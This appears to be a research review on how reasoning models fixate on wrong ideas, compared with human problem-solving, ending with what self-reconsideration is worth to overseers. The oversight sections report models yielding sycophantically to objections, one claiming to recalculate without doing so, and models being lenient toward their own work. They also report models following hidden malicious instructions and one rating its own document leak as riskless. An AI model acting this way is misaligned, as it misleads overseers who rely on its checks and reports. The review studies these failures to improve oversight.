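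Probes can also mislead because one that seems to detect a decision may detect only the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it mentioned a wrong candidate in a puzzle that it went on to solve. Their probe identified the candidate that the model was about to mention 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. But in another experiment, with Qwen3-8B reasoning at length about MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to detect than the next candidate. Boppana and colleagues' result for easy questions is also fairly safe from this objection, since forced answers showed the same pattern as the probes.

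### Predicting model failures from human ones

If thinking in words fails for the same reasons in people and models, chains of thought should harm models on the same tasks where thinking in words harms people. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested models with and without step-by-step reasoning on six tasks that people do worse on when they think in words or deliberate.

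| Task | Why thinking hurts people | Effect of reasoning on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string fits an artificial grammar | The pattern is hard to put into words | Usually harmful; GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% |
| Recognizing a face | Describing a face interferes with recognizing it | Harmful; GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | People look for a general rule | Harmful; GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes through the list instead of 2.9 |
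| Spotting a contradiction | Explaining how both statements could be true hides the conflict | Mixed; GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set |
| Judging how far water will tilt in a glass | Imagining the movement works better than words | No clear effect |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | There are too many features to keep in mind | Mostly helpful |

The prediction held for the first three tasks and failed for the others. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to differences between people and models. Models have been exposed to plenty of formal logic, unlike the participants in the original study. They probably have no sense of physical movement for words to disrupt. And a list of apartment features stays in their input, so they don't have to remember it.

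The researchers had expected human results to carry over less well to these three tasks, which makes the explanations more credible. They also drew 100,000 random samples from 378 published comparisons of models with and without chains of thought, and none showed as large an average drop in performance as their own tasks. This overstates how certain the difference is, because their 50 results come from only six tasks and aren't independent.

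Learning labels with exceptions is the task most like mental set. The models had to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One feature gave the right group for eight of the ten, and each vehicle had a unique license plate. Without reasoning, GPT-4o learned all ten by the second or third pass. With reasoning, it averaged only eight after 15 passes, although the correct answers were in its input. It probably kept looking for a general rule instead of looking up the plate. Reasoning no longer hurt its performance once the prompt included firm instructions to match the plates.

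### Which parts of the analogy hold

Models behave most like people when the first idea remains plausible, since both models and chess players are more likely to drop an idea when something clearly rules it out.

Of the causes, practice in people and training in models are the most alike. In both, repeated success with one approach makes it come up first, even though others are still available. The memory account describes both cases reasonably well, but memories in a brain may compete very differently from the way probabilities compete in a model.

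Ohlsson's account describes how models behave better than it explains why. In the league example, where three methods all relied on the same misreading, the model needs a new representation of the problem, just as the matchstick solver does. According to Ohlsson, repeated failure loosens the false assumption in people, but a model that gets the same wrong number three times has no sign of failure to respond to. People also carry the new representation over to the next problem, whereas a model that drops an assumption in one chain begins a new session with the same trained parameters.

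The blind spot for a model's own errors matches none of the three accounts. It depends on where the error appears in a conversation, whereas people became fixated both on a formula Luchins taught them and on a checkmate they thought of themselves. Another difference is that people gradually forget a misleading clue, while a wrong step in a reasoning chain stays in the model's input, word for word, until something removes it.

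## What breaks fixation in people and in models

Psychologists have tried to free people from fixation with warnings, hints and breaks. Each has a rough counterpart in models. A prompt to reconsider is like a warning, and a summary of another chain's progress is like a hint. A restart, which deletes part or all of a chain and generates it again, may have some of the effects of a break. How closely the two match depends on why breaks help people, which psychologists still dispute.

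### Warnings

In his jar experiment, Luchins warned some people, "Don't be blind." More than half of them found the shorter method, which most people miss after practice, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). The warning contained no information about the solution. It probably worked because the shorter method is easy to see once someone looks for it.

General advice helped less on a harder puzzle. Dodds, Ward and Smith, in *A Review of Experimental Research on Incubation in Problem Solving and Creativity*, describe an experiment by Olton and Johnson in which people had to divide an irregular plot of land into four equal pieces. During a 15-minute break, one group heard a lecture on mental sets and how to break them. They did no better than people who had worked without a break. Such a lecture can warn people that they may be making a false assumption, but they still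 have to work out which one.

### Breaks

Incubation means setting a problem aside and returning to it later. Of the 39 experiments that Dodds and colleagues reviewed, 26 found that it helped, 10 found no effect, and 3 found an effect only for some people.

Later reviews measured how much incubation, or taking a break from a problem, helps. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), by Sio and Ormerod, found that it helps overall. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, gives the average size of that effect as 0.29 standard deviations across 117 studies. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, found an effect of 0.393 across 52 studies of creative tasks. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who took a break would beat someone who didn't about 58% of the time on the first estimate and 61% on the second.

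These averages are a poor guide to how much breaks help people abandon a wrong approach. Sio and Ormerod found the largest benefit on tasks like listing unusual uses for a brick, which have no single right answer and no wrong approach to abandon. Breaks also helped more when people spent them on an undemanding task than when they did a demanding one or nothing at all.

A few of the experiments in Dodds and colleagues' review are closer to tests of mental set. In one, Kaplan gave people five jar problems that all used one formula, then four that also had a simpler solution. Those who did a word test in between were less likely to stick with the practiced formula. A break can therefore weaken a newly learned habit.

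Silveira asked people to join four chains of three links each into a closed loop for 15 cents, when opening a link costs 2 cents and closing one costs 3. Most people start by joining the chains end to end, which takes four links and costs 20 cents. The solution is to take one chain apart and use its three links to join the other three. When people took a 3.5-hour break after 13 minutes of work, 81% solved the puzzle, compared with 38% of those who worked without a break. An earlier experiment had suggested that a break after only three minutes helped much less. People may need time to get stuck before a break helps, though some may have kept thinking about the puzzle during it.

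Breaks don't always help, even when people are stuck. In one of Olton's experiments, chess players worked on a difficult position, and half solved it whether or not they took a two-hour break. Dominowski and Jenrick asked people to build a hat rack from two boards and a clamp. Only four of 62 people found the solution, which is to wedge the boards between floor and ceiling. After a three-minute break, 73% went back to the approach they had been trying.

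### Forgetting a misleading clue

One explanation for these mixed results is that a break helps only if the person forgets whatever was misleading them. Smith and Blankenship tested this with their picture-and-word puzzles, called rebuses. In the first experiment, people saw a rebus with a misleading clue, then tried it again without the clue, either immediately or after 5 or 15 minutes. The 15-minute group was the most likely to solve it. People who had no break remembered the clue better than those who had one.

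This result fits the forgetting account but doesn't establish it, because a longer break gives people more time for anything that might help, not just forgetting. A better test is whether breaks also help people who have not been misled.

The same two psychologists ran that test in 1991 with the three-word problems described earlier. People saw each problem with or without a misleading clue, then tried it again immediately or after reading a story for five minutes. The break helped only those who had seen misleading clues. In another experiment, a two-minute break helped more than a 30-second one, but again only when people had been misled. The same pattern appeared in later experiments with a large pool of internet volunteers, using anagrams and three-word problems. Without misleading clues, no schedule of breaks worked better than continuous work.

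*Individual and Group Performance on Insight Problems* adds that a good memory can make fixation harder to break. After a 15-minute break, individuals improved on rebuses that had come with misleading clues but not on those with helpful ones. Groups of three remembered more of the clues than individuals did, including the misleading ones. Groups usually outperform individuals on memory and problem-solving tasks, but when a group is fixated, better recall may prolong its fixation.

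### Changing the surroundings

A forgotten idea can come back. In *Old Problems in New Contexts*, Smith and Beda (2019) proposed that people associate a wrong idea with where and when they had it, so returning to the same surroundings brings it back.

In one study, students memorized sets of misleading words, each shown on a photograph of a place. For example, the words "fortune", "fat" and "chart" were meant to mislead students on the problem "luck", "belly", "pie", whose answer is "pot". The students then tried each problem on the same photograph as its misleading words. They solved 42% in the first experiment and 44% in the second, compared with 60% for other people in earlier research. They then tried each problem again, on either the same photograph or a new one, and either almost immediately or two to three minutes later.

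The delay helped more than a new photograph, which helped only after the delay. The evidence that the photograph's effect depends on the delay is fairly weak, since this dependence was statistically significant only when Smith and Beda combined the two experiments. They propose that a student who has just failed still has the misleading words in mind, and a new photograph isn't enough to displace them.

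### Unconscious work and a fresh look

The main rival explanation is that people keep working on a problem unconsciously during a break. Gilhooly defends it with experiments in which the break comes right after the instructions, before anyone has started on the problem. In one study, which asked people to think of unusual uses for an object, this early break helped more than one taken partway through. People who took the early break had not yet formed any misleading ideas to forget.

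A simpler possibility is that people secretly think about the problem during the break, when they should be doing another task. If so, they should do worse on that task. Gilhooly found no sign of this when people did anagrams or mentally rotated shapes.

The evidence for unconscious work therefore comes largely from tasks where people produce many ideas. Unconscious work may well help people produce ideas without helping them abandon a wrong assumption. The experiments with misleading clues test fixation more directly, and their results support forgetting as the explanation.

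An experiment by Segal, which Gilhooly also describes, suggests that less may be needed. People tried to find the combined area of a square and a parallelogram laid across it, which is easy once they see the figure as two triangles that slide together to form a rectangle. When they felt stuck, they took a break of 4 or 12 minutes and either did a crossword or browsed newspapers. The break helped, but neither its length nor the activity made a difference. Segal concluded that shifting attention away from the problem is enough. But most of the useful forgetting may have happened within the first four minutes.

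A language model computes nothing between sessions, so it has no counterpart to unconscious work. If a restart helps a model the way a break helps people, it does so by removing something misleading.

### Cutting out the error

Chen and colleagues turned their work on thinking traps into a restart method called TAAR, short for Trap-Aware Adaptive Restart. A small model, trained on 3,661 labeled chains, reads a chain and predicts where the trap is and how likely the reasoning model is to escape it without help. What happens next depends on the second prediction:

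- At 60% or more, the chain stays as it is.
- Between 10% and 60%, the program deletes everything from the trap onward and has the model continue from there.
- At 10% or less, it makes the same cut but also raises the randomness of the model's choices or adds an instruction to derive the solution again and list the key constraints.

The table shows average accuracy on four math contests and GPQA Diamond. For the middle column, a separate grading model scored four chains per problem and picked the best.

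| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary chains | Best of four, as graded | TAAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 48.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| 8 billion | 64.5% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| 20 billion | 67.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% |
| 120 billion | 80.6% | 80.3% | 79.2% |

Only the 8-billion-parameter model gained much. Each contest has 30 problems, with four attempts at each, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The researchers also did not compare TAAR with a simple vote among the four chains, which is often more accurate than the average chain and needs no extra computation.

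Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the largest model didn't benefit. The small model often misjudges where the trap is, and a cut can disrupt a chain that was nearly right. The second problem grows as a model improves, because more of its chains would have been right without a cut. Suppose TAAR intervenes on half of the wrong chains and corrects a fifth of those, but also intervenes on a fifth of the right chains and spoils an eighth of those. A model that starts at 65% accuracy gains 3.5 points and loses 1.6, while one that starts at 80% gains 2 points and loses 2.

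The researchers also tested whether the position of the cut matters by cutting every chain at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length instead. Their averages for this test match the main results with the HMMT contest left out, so the accuracy of ordinary chains on the same problems can be added.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary chains | Best fixed cut | Cut at the predicted trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 54.0% | 54.1% | 56.4% |
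| 20 billion | 71.5% | 73.1% | 73.9% |

Cutting at a fixed point did not help the smaller model, so its gain seems to depend on finding the trap. For the larger model, a fixed cut produced about two-thirds of the gain, so some of what looks like the removal of an error may just be the benefit of another try. All of these differences are small, however, and the best fixed cut has a slight advantage because it was picked from three positions using the results.

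The small model could distinguish trapped chains from others moderately well after reading only the first fifth of a chain, and it improved little after about the halfway point. A program could therefore save computing time by stopping failing chains early.

### Ideas from other chains

A model can also get help from chains that started differently. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* describes LeaP, a method in which many chains work on the same problem at once. At regular intervals, each chain pauses to summarize its approach and results in at most 256 tokens. A program then adds some of these summaries to the other chains' input, and those chains continue from there.

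LeaP made models much better at recovering from the bad openings described earlier. Exchanging summaries between chains cut the 14-billion-parameter model's loss from 19.88 points to 7.81. These chains were presumably continuations of the same bad opening. If so, the help came from chains that had recovered and whose summaries could pass on useful results.

The researchers compared ways of choosing which summaries to pass on. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 43.4% without summaries, 47.1% when each chain received the four summaries most like its own, and 49.9% when it received the four least like its own. Different ideas evidently helped that model more than similar ones. The choice made a difference of only 0.3 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and one point for QwQ-32B.

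However, a chain that receives summaries benefits from the other chains' work, so comparing it with a chain working alone is misleading. A vote among independent chains is a fairer comparison because it also draws on all of them. The table shows both for three math contests.

| Model size (parameters) | One chain, no summaries | One chain with summaries | Vote of 32, no summaries | Vote of 32 with summaries |
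|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 23.6% | 25.7% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| 7 billion | 42.2% | 48.0% | 57.8% | 60.0% |
| 14 billion | 53.3% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.8% |

Most of the benefit disappears when the final answer is chosen by a vote across chains. The remaining differences are about one problem in 70. Summaries mainly seem to spread answers that some chains would have found anyway.

Training the models to use summaries helped more. The researchers trained all three on about 1,000 older AIME problems, using solutions a larger model had written with LeaP. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% in the vote, solving five more problems than the original model did without summaries. Training it on solutions written without LeaP left its score unchanged at 57.8%.

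A summary can spread a mistake as easily as a correct idea. If most of the chains share a false assumption, each will receive summaries that support that assumption, much as a group with a good memory keeps passing around a misleading clue. Choosing the least similar summaries reduces this risk, but summaries can describe different methods that share an assumption, as the three methods in the league example do.

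### Separate chains and a vote

An error in one reasoning chain can't spread to chains written independently of it. Wen and colleagues' ParaThinker has a model write several separate lines of reasoning and then combine them into one answer. With eight lines, accuracy was on average 12.3 points higher than with a single chain for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 7.5 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter model. Ghosal and colleagues used the same number of tokens either to keep extending one chain with "Wait" or to write several shorter chains and take a vote. Voting was up to 20% more accurate, though the comparison somewhat favors it, because forcing a chain to continue long after it would have stopped uses tokens poorly.

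Voting across separate chains protects against a commitment made within one chain, but it can make a habit the chains share more harmful. A vote works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose each chain has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong chains give the same familiar answer. A vote among 15 chains will then be right only 21% of the time, which is worse than using a single chain. This could happen with the riddles from which researchers had removed the trick, where a habit from training leads most chains to the same clever but wrong explanation.

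### Asking the model to reconsider

For models, the closest equivalent to Luchins's warning is a prompt to reconsider. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* found that spontaneous changes of strategy seldom helped, but that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points after such a prompt.

That gain depends on how many wrong answers there were to correct. The study's main model normally solved about 35% of MATH-500. If it started near that level here, the prompt corrected a net 13% of its wrong answers (8.41 / 65). This is similar to the 7–19% that Kang and colleagues' reasoning models corrected without being asked. Those models already solved about 95% of MATH-500, so even a perfect prompt could have added only about five points.

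A prompt to look again, unlike a restart, leaves the wrong reasoning in place. Adding "Wait" helped much more with the mostly simple errors in *Self-Correction Bench* than a similar phrase did with the longer wrong solutions that Yang, Lee and colleagues planted. Such prompts, like Luchins's warning and the lecture on mental sets, seem to work best when the mistake is easy to see.

Telling a model to forget or ignore the earlier reasoning has the same weakness. It adds text to the model's input without removing any. The models in *Contextual Drag* kept imitating drafts they had judged to be wrong, so telling a model to disregard an error probably won't stop the error from influencing it either.

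### Training on bad openings

A more lasting approach is to train models to recover. Kim and colleagues did this with problems that a model nearly always solves. Such problems are usually of little use in reinforcement learning, because there are almost no failures to compare with the successes. They had the model continue from the beginnings of its rare failures. It failed more often from there, so training could reward the continuations that recovered.

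The trained model lost less accuracy when it had to continue a wrong chain, but it also became slightly less likely to follow through on a correct opening. Kim and colleagues judged this decline to be small. The underthinking view would predict the trade-off, since a model that learns to abandon bad openings will sometimes abandon good ones. Unlike every method that edits or adds text, training on bad openings doesn't need another program to detect the error first.

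### Agents that rewind and remember

Restarts are harder for agents, because their actions change things outside the text. If a coding agent deletes a configuration file that it wrongly considered unnecessary, clearing its history removes the false belief but doesn't restore the file. The agent also loses its record of why the file is missing. To undo the mistake, a program would have to restore the files along with the history, which is possible in a software project with saved versions but not after the agent has sent an email.

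Memory creates the opposite problem. Many agents save notes so that later sessions don't have to start from nothing. If the agent in the example writes down that the configuration file is unnecessary, every new session will start with that mistake. The note may do more harm than the original chain because it contains the conclusion without the reasoning that might have revealed the error. Liao and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model could readily rely on such a note, since the models they tested often built on a polished solution with one wrong number.

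LeaP's summaries carry the same risk, but other chains in the same run can contradict them, while a note in memory has no parallel chains to challenge it. An agent could reduce the risk by recording its observations separately from its conclusions, so that a later session can check whether the conclusions follow from the observations.

### Whether a fresh context counts as incubation

A fresh context is a new session that contains the problem or the answer but not the earlier reasoning. It resembles a break, but calling it incubation is questionable because the model doesn't rest, no time needs to pass, and the model can't develop an idea in the meantime. If breaks help people through unconscious work, the resemblance is superficial.

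If breaks help through forgetting, the resemblance is much closer. The chess player, the student with the misleading photograph and the model in a long chain all have something in mind, or in the input, that keeps leading them back to the same idea. A break would help the person by making that idea less accessible, and a fresh context goes further by removing it from the model's input.

This may also explain why Smith and Beda's students needed a delay and a model doesn't. The students still remembered the misleading words when the picture changed, so a new picture alone did little. A model has no memory of a session apart from its text and any saved notes, so replacing those also removes the wrong idea.

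Forgetting is more selective in people, though. Someone who returns to a puzzle usually still understands it and may remember which approaches failed. Silveira's results suggest that the work done before a break helps make the break useful. A fresh context removes that work along with the mistake. The loss can be large, since the small model in Kim and colleagues' study did much better when it continued from the opening of a successful chain than when it started from scratch. TAAR is closer to human incubation in this respect, because it keeps everything before the predicted error. But it has to find the error first, which isn't necessary with a fresh context.

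Taking a break or starting a fresh context does little to change long-term habits, such as a chess master's familiarity with the smothered mate. A fresh context should therefore help most when a model's reasoning chains solve the same problem only some of the time, and least when they all start with the same wrong idea.

Researchers could also test the forgetting account on models. In people, breaks helped only after misleading clues. Researchers could give a model either a misleading opening or a neutral one of the same length, then have it continue directly, after a long unrelated passage, or with the opening deleted. If forgetting is what matters, deletion should help only after the misleading opening, and the unrelated passage should not help at all. Rodionov and colleagues found that unrelated text before a problem made models check their work less, which gives some reason to expect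 that the passage would not help. If it did help, directing the model's attention elsewhere would be part of the reason, as Segal proposed for people.

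## What this means for oversight that asks a model to reconsider

People who supervise AI systems often rely on a model to reconsider its own work. A user asks "Are you sure?" before acting on an answer, or a developer has a model criticize and revise a draft. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that review their own proposed code changes and assistants that decide whether their own next action is safe. Someone reading a chain of thought may also take phrases like "let me check" as a sign that the model was careful.

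In each case, the overseer trusts an answer more because the model kept it after reconsidering. How much this should increase the overseer's trust depends mainly on how often the model also keeps wrong answers.

### What a confirmation is worth

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and, when asked whether it is sure, confirms 98% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
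|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Confirmed | 784 | 180 | 81.3% |
| Withdrawn | 16 | 20 | 44.4% |

A confirmation here raises the chance that an answer is right by just over one percentage point. If the model confirmed only 50% of its wrong answers, a confirmed answer would have an 88.7% chance of being right (784 / 884).

A confirmation multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the share of right answers the model confirms divided by the share of wrong answers it confirms. In the example, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 4 × 0.98 / 0.90 = 4.36 to 1. Confirming every right answer would raise the share of confirmed answers that are right to only 81.6%, so the model has to catch more of its wrong answers to improve much.

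In this example, a withdrawal is more informative than a confirmation because it lowers the chance that the original answer is right from 80% to 44%. But the model withdraws only 36 of 1,000 answers and confirms most of the wrong answers.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 math and reasoning questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" The last column of the table gives the estimated share of kept answers that were right.

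| Model | Right at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Kept answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 2 of 169 | 7 of 31 | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5% | 9 of 131 | 10 of 69 | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 72 of 133 | 6 of 67 | 50.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.5% | 6 of 73 | 12 of 127 | 36.8% |

The estimates assume that a model whose answer stayed wrong repeated the same wrong answer. It may sometimes have given a different one, which would make a kept answer more likely to be right than the table shows. This matters most for GPT-5.2. If it abandoned wrong answers as readily as right ones, a kept answer would be right 66.5% of the time, exactly as often as before the model was asked to reconsider. For the other three models, keeping an answer raised the estimated chance that it was right by at most about three percentage points. The study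 is small and these models are about a year old, so the calculation is more useful than the ranking of the models.

### Self-checks in the chain

A phrase like "wait" or "let me check" can't be strong evidence that an answer is right if nearly every chain contains one. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found such phrases in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% from two older model families. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right and 96% contain a self-check. Even if every answer without a self-check were wrong, an answer with one would be right only 83.3% of the time (80 / 96).

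What the model does after the phrase is more informative than the phrase itself. In Kang and colleagues' study, models usually repeated their previous answer, so a reader should look for something new, such as a fresh calculation or a second look at a condition of the problem.

### Yielding to objections

"Are you sure?" can also sound like a hint that the answer is wrong. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes an early experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after this question, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

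Some newer results look just as bad. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models dropped right answers 42–43% of the time when a user objected, but corrected wrong ones only 12.5–14% of the time. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave up 6–52% of right answers after "Are you sure?", even on the fifth of questions where their confidence had been highest.

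The effect of asking a model to reconsider depends a lot on how much it can write before it answers again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions, then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The table compares Qwen3-4B's results with short and long replies on the same 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Its built-in reasoning mode was off, so any reasoning had to fit in the reply.

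| Longest reply allowed | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With short replies, the answers the model kept were right about 67% of the time, hardly more than the 66% for all its first answers. With long replies, the answers it kept were right at least 75% of the time. Asking a model to reconsider can therefore help overseers judge whether its answer is right when the model has room to work through the problem again. Asking for a quick yes or no may prevent that work.

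Lee also tried to make Qwen3-4B less sycophantic by altering its internal activity. One setting stopped it from dropping any right answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had no room to reason in this test, so the result may not apply to full replies, but it shows why a low rate of yielding is not enough. A model that never changes its answer has the lowest possible rate, but its confirmations give no evidence that the answer is right.

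Models can also respond very differently to the same objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven closed models, six of them on arithmetic problems that require updating two counters over many rounds. They compared each reply to an objection with a reply to the same conversation without the objection, because models sometimes change their answers even when nobody has objected.

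Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation when a user objected. It showed numerical work in 15% of replies when there was no objection and in 70–91% after most of the polite objections. At least 84% of the replies that showed work ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in. When a user stated the opposite opinion and it replied without showing any work, it changed its answer 98% of the time, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. In one case it had correctly traced 54 rounds of a problem, but after the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, showed no work and gave a new, wrong value.

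Both models ran without extended reasoning, so they may do better with it. But the contrast gives overseers a reason to check whether a changed answer comes with a new calculation, and to trust it more if it does than if it comes with only an apology.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

A model's earlier reasoning can make objections to its answer less effective. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrong answers to defend, either alone or with a full derivation that contained one corrupted step. Objections were 29–41 percentage points less effective at getting it to drop the answer when the derivation was included. The experiment used only 21 sets of problems, but it suggests that a reviewer might do better without seeing the reasoning behind an answer.

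*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

The table gives an F1 score for each condition. F1 combines precision, the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, with recall, the share of planted errors that the review found. A perfect review would score 100%.

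| Review | What the reviewer saw | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with instructions | The work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

The only statistically robust difference is between the fresh session and the second review in the same session. A single review in the original session did about as well as a fresh one. These results support only the narrow advice that someone who wants a second review should probably start a new session for it.

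Even that advice needs caution, because the reviews in the original session were in Korean, like the work itself, while those in fresh sessions were in English. This difference could have helped the fresh sessions if the model reasons better in English, or hurt them because the scoring program compared each reported problem with a Korean description.

Song originally reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives and ranked first in every run, but the updated paper withdraws both claims. The fresh session ranked first only in the first run. Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review because its records might not be genuine model output. Most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the program that wrote the result files. With the run included, the fresh session would still have significantly beaten all three alternatives, so the conclusion depends heavily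 on whether that run is counted.

More than 70% of the planted errors went undetected in each of the four conditions, although the automatic scoring may not have counted some correct findings. Planted errors are also often easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

### Leniency toward one's own work

A model that gives in too easily to a user may still not question its own answers enough. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that the same models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it and also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it.

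Khullar and colleagues measured this leniency by having ten models rate the same work either in the conversation where they wrote it or in a new context, where it appeared in the user's message. In one coding test, when models rated code changes in a new context, a randomly chosen change that passed the program's tests had a 99% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen one that failed. That chance fell to 92% when the model rated its work in its next turn, and to 89% when it did so in the same reply.

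In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after following malicious instructions hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but as 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

Telling a model that it had written the code barely changed its ratings. The bias depended on the work appearing in the model's own turn, so moving the work to a new context is a more promising remedy than hiding who wrote it.

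But a new context doesn't remove all leniency. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small open-weight models questions about medical images, then had each model judge its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. They also judged one another's wrong answers without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

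The models may have favored their own answers because they repeated the same mistakes when checking, rather than because they recognized their own work. A model that mistakes a shadow for a tumor may see a tumor again when it checks, and any answer that says so will look right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) revisited earlier studies of favoritism by replacing a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often preferred that one too. In one reading test, Llama 4 Scout preferred its own wrong answer to a right one 35% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it preferred another model's wrong answer. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance after this correction.

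Hiding the author would help against favoritism, but it can't help a model that misreads the image twice.

Asking for a confidence rating doesn't avoid the problem either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers from a user. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, and that the probabilities it assigns to the words of the answer are a better guide to whether the answer is right.

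### Why a new session can repeat an error

A fresh context doesn't remove habits from training, so a model can repeat its mistake in a new session. Jin and colleagues tested this by having models answer the image questions again without seeing their first answers. When the first answer was wrong, the second matched it or was compatible with it 79% of the time.

Missing knowledge has the same effect. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied 81 factual errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked the question a second time. Asking several more times corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording. Ordinary errors would be easier to correct, because Tran chose only errors the model had already repeated. But overseers select for similar errors when they keep asking about an answer that a model has already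 confirmed. They can't multiply the odds of a correct answer again for each new confirmation, because the errors a model repeats once are the ones it is most likely to repeat again.

Statisticians express this overlap as an effective number of independent opinions. If N attempts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6. The correlation can be much higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports 0.906 between two attempts by the same small model at estimating unknown quantities. At that level, 30 attempts are worth only 1.1.

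Using another model helps, but different models often make the same mistakes. The correlation between different models in that study was still 0.591. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

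New evidence corrects persistent errors better than another opinion does. In Tran's study, adding one retrieved sentence corrected 67–76% of these errors when the sentence contained the answer and at most 12% when it didn't, by the main scoring method. For the medical images, Jin and colleagues turned the disagreement between two possible answers into a narrow visual question, such as which side of the image a feature is on, and asked it in a fresh context that contained neither answer. An early version of this check caught 24% of the wrong answers the models had accepted but also rejected 12% of the right ones they had accepted. The check therefore helps only if right answers don't greatly outnumber wrong ones among those accepted.

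### Testing whether reconsideration adds information

An overseer can test how well reconsideration works by trying it on problems with known answers. The problems should resemble the real work, and the mistakes should be the model's own. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias often disappeared when models rated code by other models, so a test on that code would have made the models' reviews of their own work look more reliable than they were.

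The overseer then asks the model to reconsider, as it would in practice, and counts how many right and wrong answers the model keeps. From these counts, the overseer can calculate how often a confirmed answer is right. Subtracting the model's original accuracy from that rate gives what Lu and colleagues call verifier gain, which is 1.3 percentage points in the opening example and 8.7 for the reviewer that confirms only half of the wrong answers. The reviewer's own accuracy is a poor substitute because, if 80% of answers are right, a reviewer that approves everything is correct 80% of the time but has a verifier gain of zero.

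Lu and colleagues calculated this gain for 37 models on nine sets of problems. It was smallest when models reviewed their own answers and largest when the reviewer came from a different model family. Reasoning training made models better at reviewing other families' answers but reduced their gain from reviewing their own, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving the problem.

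Even a positive gain doesn't prove that the review added information. Suppose a model answers all of 500 easy questions correctly and 300 of 500 hard ones. When asked to reconsider, it confirms all its answers to the easy questions and a random half of its answers to the hard ones. Confirmed answers are then right 650 / 750 = 86.7% of the time, up from 80%, although the review doesn't separate right from wrong answers to the hard questions. An overseer who already knew which questions were hard would learn nothing from it. The test should therefore compare confirmed and withdrawn answers among questions of similar difficulty, or among answers given with similar confidence.

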